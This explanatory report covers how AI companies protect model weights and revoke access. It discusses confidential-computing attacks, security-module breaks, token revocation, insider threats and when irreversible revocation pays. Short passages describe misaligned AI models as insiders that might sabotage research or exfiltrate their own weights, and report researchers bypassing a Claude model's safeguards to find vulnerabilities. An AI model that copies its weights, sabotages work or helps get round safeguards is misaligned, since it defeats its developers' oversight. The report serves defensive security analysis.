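Shen and Qin's May 2026 attack requires no microscope. It targets SEV-SNP, the confidential-computing feature of EPYC Milan, a server processor of the kind that hosts accelerators.

Each Milan chip has a 256-bit root secret in its fuses. The chip repeatedly applies a one-way function to this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestations. It applies the function more times for older firmware. Newer firmware can therefore calculate the keys of older versions, but not the reverse, so someone who breaks into old firmware can only sign as old firmware. But anyone who has the root secret can calculate the key for every version.

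After start-up, the hardware blocks software from reading the root secret. But Shen and Qin found that code running on the chip's security processor, a small separate processor, could still burn the fuses that store it. They used this to obtain the secret in two ways. One made the chip accept their own signing key in place of AMD's. The other recovered the secret bit by bit and left all 256 of its fuses burnt, which destroyed the secret on the chip but gave the attacker a copy.

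The attacker needs full control of the host computer and the ability to replace its firmware, which server owners can often do remotely. The attacker doesn't have to open the case. Shen and Qin credit an earlier team, led by Robert Buhren, with extracting root secrets from AMD processors up to the Milan generation, but that attack required physical access. An attacker who has the root secret can forge valid attestations for any firmware version, even one that AMD hasn't released.

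#### AMD's response

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) covers only the first stage, in which the attacker gets code running on the security processor. AMD calls this a "legacy attack" that it mitigated in 2021 and says isn't possible on newer firmware. Shen and Qin point out that an attacker can reinstall the old firmware, because Milan's permanent start-up code doesn't block it. When they reported the fuse flaw in April 2026, AMD replied that it didn't think any action was necessary, since the attack depended on the earlier flaw.

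That reply shouldn't reassure a company that uses attestation to protect its model weights. AMD's 2021 fix assumed that a downgraded chip could sign only as a downgraded chip, but an attacker who has the root secret can bypass that restriction.

The finding may not apply to newer AMD processors. Shen and Qin examined two later generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, and both have an extra firmware check that closes the first-stage flaw. They didn't test whether software can burn the secret fuses on those chips. If it can, an attacker would still need another way to run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a possible way to do so on Milan and some newer models. That attack requires physical access, and AMD released mitigations for it in December 2025.

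#### What a forged attestation would get

An attacker who controlled a Milan server and had its root secret could forge an attestation to get the example company's security module to release the weights key to an unprotected machine. The attacker could then copy the weights before the company destroyed the wrapping key.

Checking the accelerator as well doesn't remove the dependence on the host. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system that a remote party verifies through two reports, one on the host's protected software and one on the GPU. The company can't replace a secret stored in fuses, so its safest response would be to stop releasing keys to Milan servers that other people control.

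### Attacks on confidential computing for less than $1,000

Confidential computing encrypts data in main memory, but the encrypted data still travels between the processor and the memory modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that put a small circuit board, called an interposer, in that path.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, with interposers that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Intel (2025) acknowledges that both attacks can be used against the keys that sign its processors' attestations. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, also works on AMD servers and uses a board that costs less than €50.

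In the third attack, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They needed control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with fully up-to-date security and used it to sign false reports. They also presented a GPU report from another computer to pass the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing while running work without any protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

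| Attack | Equipment cost | Affected servers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Intel with DDR4 | Exposes attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | Intel and AMD with DDR4 | Gives access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Intel and AMD with DDR5 | Forges Intel attestations and extracts keys from AMD virtual machines |

Neither AMD nor Intel treats this as a flaw it has to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigations. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope in a separate notice, which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms involved. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors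 with an update. Some services have responded by accepting attestations only from processors they know are in secure places.

These attacks would help a dishonest data-centre technician who copied the weights key before the company destroyed the wrapping key, but they wouldn't restart a halted accelerator or recover a key that no longer exists anywhere.

### Past breaks of hardware security modules

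Copying is also the main danger for the module that holds the wrapping key. Petrie and Aarne report no publicly known break of the four top-rated devices from IBM and Private Machines, but they note that an older IBM model was broken.

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from IBM's 4758 module without opening its highly rated tamper-responsive casing. They exploited a flaw, which IBM later fixed, in the software that banks ran on the module. The attack required about 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a circuit board costing about $1,000 and two days of calculation.

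In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, then at the security company Ledger, described flaws in another manufacturer's module that let an attacker remotely extract all its secrets without logging in. The attacker could also install altered firmware that survived later updates. The manufacturer released fixes.

Neither attack would have triggered sensors that detect drilling or unusual temperatures. If someone had used either one against the example company's module, they would still have had a copy of its wrapping key even after the module erased the key as designed. A module's physical rating is therefore only part of the evidence that its keys have never left it.

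### One chip or ten thousand

An attack that works on one chip in a laboratory may be useless to someone who needs to unlock thousands. Suppose an attack took a laboratory a day and a half per chip, roughly as long as reading the RP2350's antifuses. At 250 working days a year, it would need three years to unlock the 500 stolen accelerators and 60 years to unlock 10,000, by which time the accelerators would be obsolete.

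Software attacks are much easier to repeat across many machines than physical attacks. Every Milan processor has a different root secret, so an attacker has to repeat Shen and Qin's attack on each server, but doesn't have to open any of them. Stealing an authoriser's key would be worse, because the thief could then, with almost no extra effort, sign licences for every chip that trusts that key.

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch with this difference in mind. He considers, among other opponents, a secret project with a billion dollars. That is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, easily enough to pay for some laboratory work on each one. However, a defender normally has to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success, but Petrie's thousands of security blocks reverse this.

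Suppose a chip had 10,000 blocks and an attacker had to disable 5,000 of them. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of working without damaging the chip, the chance that all 5,000 would work would be 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. The attacker would ruin roughly 149 chips for every one unlocked. Petrie adds that the most common editing tools are too coarse for the features of modern accelerators, and that blocks could run their checks at random times so that one glitch wouldn't hit them all.

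This calculation treats the edits as independent, so it applies to a laboratory working block by block but not to a flaw that all the blocks share. A mistake in the licence-checking circuit or a backdoor added during manufacture could open all 10,000 blocks at once. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, auditing the design, and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

Ansari also objects that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against glitches and against attacks that infer secrets from power use or radio emissions. More protection would mean bigger blocks or fewer of them. But even at twice the size, 10,000 blocks would need only about 1% of an H100's transistors, so this seems more like a design problem than a reason to abandon the idea.

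A flexHEG enclosure depends much more on a single barrier. Based on public evidence, Petrie and Aarne judge the best enclosures very difficult to defeat, but they think states can probably already do it. They can't say how much it would cost per device. Manufacturers keep most details of their enclosures secret, which makes outside estimates harder.

Petrie wrote or co-wrote both proposals, so they don't represent rival camps. His redundancy argument looks stronger against a laboratory that has to attack chips one at a time, but nobody has built the blocks, whereas companies already sell small devices in tamper-responsive enclosures. Petrie also lists enclosures among the defences for his blocks, so the two designs could work together. For either design, the cost of unlocking chips in large numbers matters more than whether a state could unlock one.

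### Evidence of tampering as a realistic standard

Ansari argues that hardware controls don't have to be tamper-proof to be useful, and that the standard should depend on the attacker:

- Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and software, and existing security features could stop many of them if manufacturers used them properly.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also glitch some chips or extract their secrets. Breaking the controls should cost them more than obeying the rules.
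- States could edit or completely reverse-engineer chips. The aim should be for any large effort to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

Ansari's model for the last case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check seals and records at nuclear sites but cannot make cheating physically impossible. He thinks editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. He worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory, because it would affect an entire production run.

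Inspectors could look for tampering by opening a random sample of devices. If a country had 10,000 sealed accelerators and had tampered with 500, a sample of 60 would include at least one tampered device about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). If inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, they would still catch at least one about 78% of the time. Cheating on a scale large enough to matter would therefore be risky, even if each seal was imperfect.

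However, inspectors who rely on attestation would need seals or cameras covering the whole server, not just seals around each accelerator. KU Leuven reports that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace. They could attach an interposer to the host's memory and later remove it without breaking the accelerator seals.

Evidence of tampering also deters only an owner who fears being caught. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider it enough for checking past use, but where the owner might openly break an agreement, they want enclosures that disable the chip. The thieves who took the example company's 500 accelerators do not intend to let anyone inspect the chips, so a broken seal would not deter them.

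## Does hardware stop privilege escalation and insiders better than software does?

An attacker who breaks into the example company over the network, or who already works there, can try to gain permissions the company never gave him or keep ones it has withdrawn. He doesn't need to open a chip to do this. How well the company can stop him depends on where it stores its list of permissions and who can edit it.

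### Lists, roles and tokens

Access control in most software starts with a permission list of the people and programs that may use a file or service. An entry for the encrypted weights might let one engineer read the file and another replace it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system, which runs the computer's other programs and controls what each can reach, looks up the entry and allows or refuses the request.

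Maintaining separate entries for every employee is tedious, so administrators usually attach permissions to roles. A "model operator" role might let its members load the weights on any server. When an engineer leaves the team, an administrator removes her from the role and she loses all its permissions at once.

Checking a password and looking up a role for every request would be slow, so most systems do both once, at login, and then issue a session token. The token is a short message containing the user's identity, permissions and an expiry time. The login service signs it with a private key. Other servers check the signature with the matching public key, so they don't have to contact the login service.

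Most tokens work for anyone who presents them, like a cinema ticket. In 2021, hackers captured a Microsoft employee's token and used it to enter the company's internal network as that employee, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government panel, was reviewing a later attack by the same group.

### Why a dismissed employee can stay logged in

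Suppose the dismissed custodian was also an engineer whose account let her read the decrypted weights on one server. She logs in at 9:00 and receives a token valid for an hour. At 9:05 the company disables her account. She can't log in again, but the server accepts any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking with the login service, so hers works until 10:00.

An hour is long enough to copy the whole model, which takes about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second. Shorter-lived tokens leave her less time, but every program has to renew its token more often. The figures below assume one program for each of the company's 10,000 accelerators.

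| Token lifetime | Most she could copy before the token expires | Renewals per second across the company |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The whole file | 0.1 |
| 1 hour | The whole file | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 300 gigabytes, or 15% | 33 |
| 1 minute | 60 gigabytes, or 3% | 167 |

She couldn't run the model with 15% of its weights. But with one-minute tokens, a fault in the login service would lock out every program in the company within a minute.

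The servers could instead check every request with the login service, which would remove the delay but also the main benefit of tokens. Or the login service could send out a list of cancelled tokens, but that works only once the list arrives, and an attacker who controls a server's network connection can block it. Many systems also issue a second, longer-lived token that a program can exchange for new short-lived ones, and the company has to cancel that too.

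Chip licences would have the same delay, because a chip could keep running until its allowance ran out.

### What an attacker can do with the operating system

Every operating system has an account with the highest privileges, often called root, which administrators use to manage the machine. An attacker who starts with an ordinary account may find a bug that gives him root's powers. This is privilege escalation, and it lets him change how the operating system checks permissions. He can then:

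- put a deleted account back on the list, or create a new one;
- alter the code that reads the list, so that it approves every request;
- read other programs' memory, including any tokens and keys in it;
- set the clock back, so that expired tokens look valid on that server.

Imagine first that the company has no security module and keeps the weights key in an ordinary file that only the program that loads the model may read. At 9:00, an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account becomes root on one server. By 9:01 he has copied the 32-byte key. The company notices the intrusion at 9:30 and disables the engineer's account, but the intruder has already created a second account on the server. At 10:00 the company disconnects the server and reinstalls all its software.

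The intruder has now lost access to the server, but he still has the weights key and can decrypt any copy of the file he has taken or obtains later. The company can re-encrypt its own copies under a new key, but it can't do anything about the ones he has.

The access a revoked user can restore depends on which machine he controls. With root on an ordinary server, he can override only that server's checks, but with root on the login server, he could copy the private key that signs tokens and write himself a token for anything in the company.

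### The same intruder and a security module

When the wrapping key is in a security module, an intruder who becomes root on the server gains much less. He can't copy the key, because it never enters the server's memory, and he can't add himself to the module's list of users, because root on the server has no special powers over the module.

However, the program that loads the model is on that list. The intruder can copy the program's login details from memory or make the program send requests for him. The module receives a permitted request from an authorised caller and carries it out. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

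In the example, the damage is serious because the module returns the weights key to the server, so at 9:01 the intruder has the same 32 bytes he would have had without a module. The module helps in other ways. If each model has its own wrapping key and this program may use only one of them, the other models stay safe. The module's log shows which keys the program requested. When an officer deletes the program's entry at 9:30, the intruder can't restore it.

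A signing key is safer than the weights key because it never leaves the module. Suppose the module signs jobs for the accelerators, and each signature expires after six hours. An intruder who controls the program that submits jobs might obtain ten signatures a second for half an hour, or 18,000 in total. Once the company cuts the program off, he can't get any more, and the last one expires six hours later. If he had copied the signing key from a file, he could have signed jobs on his own computer for as long as the company's servers trusted that key, and the company's logs would have shown nothing.

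The company could limit the module, or a service in front of it, to 100 signatures an hour, and the intruder would then get about 100 instead of 18,000. Requiring five custodians to approve every job would stop him unless he could deceive them, but few companies would gather five people hundreds of times a day. They are more likely to require a quorum only for rare operations and let programs handle the routine ones, so an intruder would do better to look for a program with broad permissions than to attack the quorum.

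### How hackers used a stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had a private key that Microsoft used to sign session tokens, so they could sign their own tokens and didn't need anyone's password.

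Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no system to warn anyone that a key was getting old, and it revoked the 2016 key 27 months late.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft published its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and it hadn't properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. So the consumer key gave the hackers access to business and government email too.

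The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft hadn't noticed, using an alert its staff had written for a log available only to customers who paid extra. The department contacted Microsoft on June 16, and Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24. Microsoft also had to clear stored login data from other systems to cancel the credentials the hackers had derived from the key. The hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggested the revocation had worked.

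The hackers had their own copy of the key, so destroying Microsoft's copy would not have stopped them. Their access ended when Microsoft's servers stopped accepting the key's signatures. That is the same kind of revocation as burning a fuse to cancel a firmware key, except that Microsoft could do it centrally and could have reversed it. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, which helped the investigators because every new signature had to come from the hackers.

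Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file of a program's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised it had no evidence that any dump contained the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up alerts for old ones.

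#### What Microsoft has changed

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved the keys that sign access tokens for consumer and business accounts to hardware security modules and protected areas of Windows, and that the keys were replaced automatically. It has since moved the service that signs consumer tokens to confidential virtual machines, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft reported that about 95% of the virtual machines that sign business tokens had also moved by November 2025.

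If the key did escape from a server's memory, a security module would probably have prevented the theft. It would not have fixed the confusion between consumer and business keys, because that flaw was in the software that checked signatures. An intruder who controlled the signing service could still use a module to sign false tokens, so it makes sense to also protect the machines that send signing requests.

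Replacing keys automatically may be the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on knowing how a thief got in. If Microsoft replaced a key every month and its servers promptly stopped accepting the old one, a stolen copy would be useless within about a month, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

### Five kinds of insider

An insider starts with permissions that an outsider would have to steal. Security hardware affects some insiders much more than others.

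| Insider | What hardware can prevent | What the insider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as an engineer who runs the model | Copying the wrapping key or changing who may use it | Copy anything the system displays, and misuse the model through a valid account |
| Host administrator | Copying the wrapping key or restoring a deleted user of the module | Read keys and weights from an unprotected server's memory, or send requests through an authorised program |
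| Key custodian | Acting alone, if the module requires a quorum | Approve a harmful request if four others agree, or keep a share of a backup |
| Firmware signer | Installing firmware alone, if the device also needs the owner's approval | Sign firmware that removes a check, and persuade the owner to install it |
| Chip maker's employee | Reading secrets that each chip generates for itself after it leaves the factory | Add a backdoor to the design, or copy secrets that the factory writes into chips |

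Hardware helps most against the host administrator, who can override any software control on the same machine, and least against the user, who needs access to do her job.

Companies therefore also have to decide whom to trust. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for AI companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft sorts employees into five levels by what they can access, with new background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve operations on the most sensitive weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the highest level. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the equipment.

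Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can screen its staff well enough against such an attacker, and suggest governments may have to help. A quorum has the same limitation. A government that can bribe or threaten one custodian may be able to do the same to five, although each extra approach raises the risk that someone reports it.

A malicious employee at the chip maker is hard to stop because the customer isn't there when the tampering happens. The draft calls for companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Such a test would catch a missing feature, but it probably wouldn't find a secret command known only to the person who added it.

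#### AI models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy its weights out of the company. In July 2026, AI agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

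The draft has no controls specifically for misaligned models yet, though it says many defences against foreign governments would also work against them. A security module applies the same permission checks whether a request comes from a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. If an agent's credentials allow it to sign jobs but not to unwrap the weights key, the module won't unwrap the key, however persuasive or skilful the agent is. But an agent that took over a program with broader permissions could misuse them just as a human intruder could.

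### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple has dealt with the risk from its own administrators by giving up the ability to change a security module's rules. The modules protect iCloud Keychain, which stores customers' passwords. A customer who loses all her devices can recover her passwords from Apple's servers with the help of an escrow record, an encrypted record of what her new device needs to unlock the keychain. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes the recovery:

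1. The customer signs in with her Apple Account password and responds to a text message sent to her phone number.
2. She enters her iCloud security code. Her device proves to a cluster of security modules that she knows the code, without sending the code to Apple.
3. Each module in the cluster separately checks that she hasn't made too many attempts.
4. If a majority of the modules agree, the cluster decrypts the escrow record and sends it to her device.
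5. The device uses the record to unlock the keys that encrypt her keychain.

After several failed attempts, the cluster locks the record, and the user has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record, and the keychain is lost forever.

The limit on guesses matters because people choose short codes. If a customer's code had six random digits, an attacker with ten guesses would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of finding it. Without a limit, a computer could quickly try all million possibilities, so an administrator who could remove the limit could get into almost any customer's keychain.

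The limit is part of the modules' firmware, and changing that firmware required special administrative cards, which Apple destroyed. If someone tries to alter the firmware or access the private key that protects the records, the cluster deletes the key. Every customer whose record depended on that key then receives a message that the record is gone, and can enrol again.

This prevents the administrator from weakening the rule. A support employee can grant a customer more attempts after a lock but can't raise her total above ten. Because of the majority vote, tampering with one module's counter wouldn't be enough to exceed that limit.

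However, Apple can't repair a firmware bug without losing the private key, so it would presumably have to set up a new cluster and ask customers to enrol again. The arrangement also can't protect against an insider who altered the firmware before Apple destroyed the cards, and outsiders have to trust Apple's account of what it did.

The example company couldn't safely copy Apple's approach for its quorum. If it destroyed every means of changing the module's rules, it could never replace a custodian and would eventually have too few for a quorum. Apple's rule can stay the same for years because it doesn't name any employees.

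#### A passcode for firmware updates

Google chose a less drastic safeguard for Titan M, the security chip it introduced in its Pixel 3 phone in 2018. Titan M installs new firmware only after the phone's owner enters the passcode. Google can still fix bugs, but an employee who signed malicious firmware couldn't use it to break into a stolen or seized phone that was locked.

The example company could do something similar by requiring a quorum to approve firmware for its security module and its accelerators. Caliptra's optional owner signature would allow this on the accelerators if nobody could switch the requirement off. Five honest custodians could still approve a malicious update because they trusted the manufacturer and hadn't examined the code.

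### What Linwei Ding had already copied

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on the company's AI data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. During the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another.

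Google had many of the usual software controls. It limited the files to certain employees, required two-factor logins, recognised individual devices and logged file transfers. But Ding was allowed to read the files. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, the 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted their contents into a notes app and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which Google's monitoring software didn't catch.

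The indictment and the trial evidence give this sequence for the following months:

- On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files, and Google questioned him about them.
- On December 8, he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies.
- Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.
- On December 26, he resigned. Google locked his laptop remotely a few days later.
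- On January 6, 2024, the FBI searched his home and found the files in an online account.

If these dates are right, Ding downloaded the files after promising in writing that they were gone. Google revoked his access about 19 months after the first upload. Even if it had locked his laptop on December 2, most of the files would already have been in his personal account for at least seven months. Revoking his access faster or more permanently, such as by destroying a key or burning a fuse in the laptop, would not have affected those copies.

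A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but let the others stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

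#### Slowing down the copying

Model weights should be easier than design documents to protect from someone like Ding. An engineer has to read design documents to use them, but she can usually work with a model without her own copy of its weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" and physically limiting how much data can leave, so that nobody could send the weights out even if the other defences failed.

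If the limit were 1 megabyte per second, transferring the example company's 2-terabyte file out would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice and cut off the connection. But 10 megabytes of documents would take only ten seconds, so the same limit would do little to protect trade secrets like the ones Ding took.

### Gaps in current accelerators

A host administrator can read the example company's weights key because the server decrypts the weights before passing them to the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that receive the data still encrypted, decrypt it internally and encrypt whatever they send back to the host. Each accelerator would control its own memory and run only signed code, so taking over the host would not expose the weights.

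They find that commercial accelerators don't yet fully protect against privilege escalation and insiders. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness in that processor can also affect the accelerator. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

Current accelerators also have no defence against "composition attacks", which combine operations that are each authorised. For example, one approved program might copy some of the weights into temporary memory, and another might write its contents to a results file. Both programs would have valid signatures, and checking each one separately wouldn't reveal that together they leak the weights. Similarly, a security module can't detect from a single valid request that an intruder sent it.

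The draft suggests two possible solutions. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the owner to trust the host's processor. Its firmware verifies the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The second is for a company to combine operations into larger programs and run only those it had verified couldn't leak data, either alone or together. This wouldn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it would be more work for the company.

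New hardware features take years to develop, and customers have to request them before the chip's design is final. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. For the example company's existing accelerators, it is more practical to limit which programs may request the weights key and how much data can leave the building.

### Choosing between the four controls

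After discovering an intrusion, the company should usually start with the controls it can reverse. It can disable accounts and delete the affected program's entry from the security module within minutes, and restore both if the alarm was false. It can then work out which keys the intruder might have copied before deciding whether to destroy a key or burn any fuses.

The comparison below assumes that the company has set up each control properly and that the intruder has no physical access.

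| Control | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Resistance to a host administrator | Resistance to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software control | Seconds for new logins, but old tokens work until they expire | One person, file or action | Easy | Low, because the administrator can change the checks | Low against administrators, and no protection against authorised users who copy files |
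| HSM policy | Applies to the next request, but keys already released still work | One person, program or key | Easy for an officer or a quorum | High for keys that stay inside, low for requests from an authorised program | Good against one custodian if there is a quorum, weak against someone who can change the firmware |
| Key destruction | A fraction of a second per copy, but finding every copy may take days | Everything that depends on the key | None, unless a copy survives | High once every copy is gone | High afterwards, but an insider may have kept a copy |
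| Fuses | Microseconds to burn, but often no effect until the chip restarts | One key or function on one chip | None | High if the chip's root of trust enforces the setting | Good against the company's own staff, weak against a chip maker's employee who adds a backdoor |

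## What does permanence cost when a revocation is mistaken or malicious?

If the example company disables an innocent engineer's account, it can restore the account the same day, but it can't restore a key or a chip that it destroys by mistake. Permanence is therefore justified only when the danger of someone wrongly undoing a revocation outweighs the value that the owner could permanently lose.

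### A rule for when permanence pays

Suppose the company hears that a hostile group is about to seize its data centre and use all 10,000 accelerators. It could lock the accelerators in a way that its own staff can later reverse, or it could disable them for good. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the revocation is warranted, meaning here that the threat is real;
- *r*, the chance that the wrong party would undo a reversible lock, for example by stealing a key or threatening an administrator;
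- *H*, the harm that would follow, in dollars;
- *C*, the value that a permanent revocation would destroy.

A reversible lock leads to harm only if the threat is real (probability *p*) and the wrong party then undoes the lock (probability *r*). If that harm is *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *r* × *H*. Permanent revocation causes a loss *C*, so it is the better choice only if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*.

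At an illustrative $30,000 each, the accelerators are worth $300 million. If the company is 90% sure of the threat and sees a 5% chance that the group could undo the lock, then

*H* > $300 million ÷ (0.9 × 0.05) ≈ $6.7 billion.

Stolen computing time would rarely do that much damage, although a large cyberattack might.

Greater certainty about the threat barely lowers the threshold. Even if *p* were 1, *H* would have to exceed $6 billion. The strength of the reversible lock matters much more. If *r* were 50%, the threshold would fall to about $670 million. If *r* were 1%, it would rise to about $33 billion, so a company with a good reversible lock has little reason to destroy its chips.

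The same rule favours destruction when the loss is small. With *p* and *r* unchanged:

| What the company destroys | Value lost (*C*) | Harm must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 accelerators | $300 million | $6.7 billion |
| The key to an old model that it could rebuild for $45,000 | $45,000 | $1 million |
| A dismissed custodian's smart card | $50 | $1,100 |

Erasing the key of a drive that its owner is throwing away costs even less, because the owner no longer wants the data.

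### What the rule leaves out

*C* should include only value that the owner would otherwise have recovered. If the company would never have unlocked the accelerators after a real threat, permanence costs it something only when the threat was false, which is 10% of the time. The expected loss is then $30 million, and the threshold drops from $6.7 billion to about $670 million. However, the loss exceeds the price of the chips if customers go without service for months while the company waits for replacements.

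Permanence can also deter theft. Thieves might sell locked accelerators to a buyer who hopes to unlock them, but permanently disabled ones are scrap. If this deterred thieves from taking 500 accelerators, it would save the company $15 million without anyone triggering a revocation. For the deterrent to work, the thieves would have to know about the mechanism and believe that it worked.

The rule also assumes that both kinds of revocation take effect equally fast. An owner can't send a lock command to a chip that thieves keep offline, whereas a tamper-responsive enclosure could act within about a millisecond. But a faster decision leaves less time to check the evidence, which lowers *p*.

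Finally, *p* and *r* are guesses. If the company replaced the 5% with 1% or 20%, nobody could prove it wrong, and the answer would change far more than it would from any refinement of the formula.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The evidence for a revocation can change soon after it takes effect, as it did when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on June 12 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models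 for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported, but Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

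Anthropic has an interest in describing the alarm as exaggerated, and the reversal doesn't prove that the order was a mistake on June 12. The researchers had found a real gap, and the new classifier closed most of it. But permanence would have been a bad choice whether or not the order was justified, because if Anthropic had destroyed the weights, it would have had no model left to protect with the new classifier 18 days later.

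### Sabotage by revocation

A saboteur can make the owner's own hardware do the damage just by triggering an irreversible command, without having to get a secret out of the building as a spy would. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the saboteur doesn't need to read anything.

Petrie's list of threats to his off-switch includes an attacker destroying every copy of the authoriser's private keys, which would permanently disable the chips without the attacker going near them. A million chips at $30,000 each would be $30 billion of hardware. An extortionist could instead steal one copy, delete the rest and offer to sell it back. Paying might get the chips running again, but the extortionist could keep a copy and sign licences for anyone. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, with certified security modules and strict physical access controls wherever the keys are stored.

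Attackers already use ordinary destructive commands against device owners. On March 11, 2026, hackers disrupted the global network of Stryker, a US medical technology company. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, they probably got into Stryker's device-management console, then reportedly used its remote-wipe feature to reset the company's devices. Staff can set up a wiped laptop again, but they couldn't restore an accelerator after someone destroyed its essential circuits.

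A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to secure such consoles. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that CISA's advice includes requiring a second administrator to approve device wipes. The second approval makes sabotage harder but slows down an honest administrator who needs to wipe a stolen laptop quickly.

### False alarms

If a device responds automatically, a false alarm can destroy an accelerator without any attacker. Petrie and Aarne therefore require false alarms to be rare in a flexHEG device, both in its tamper sensors and in its checks on the accelerator's work.

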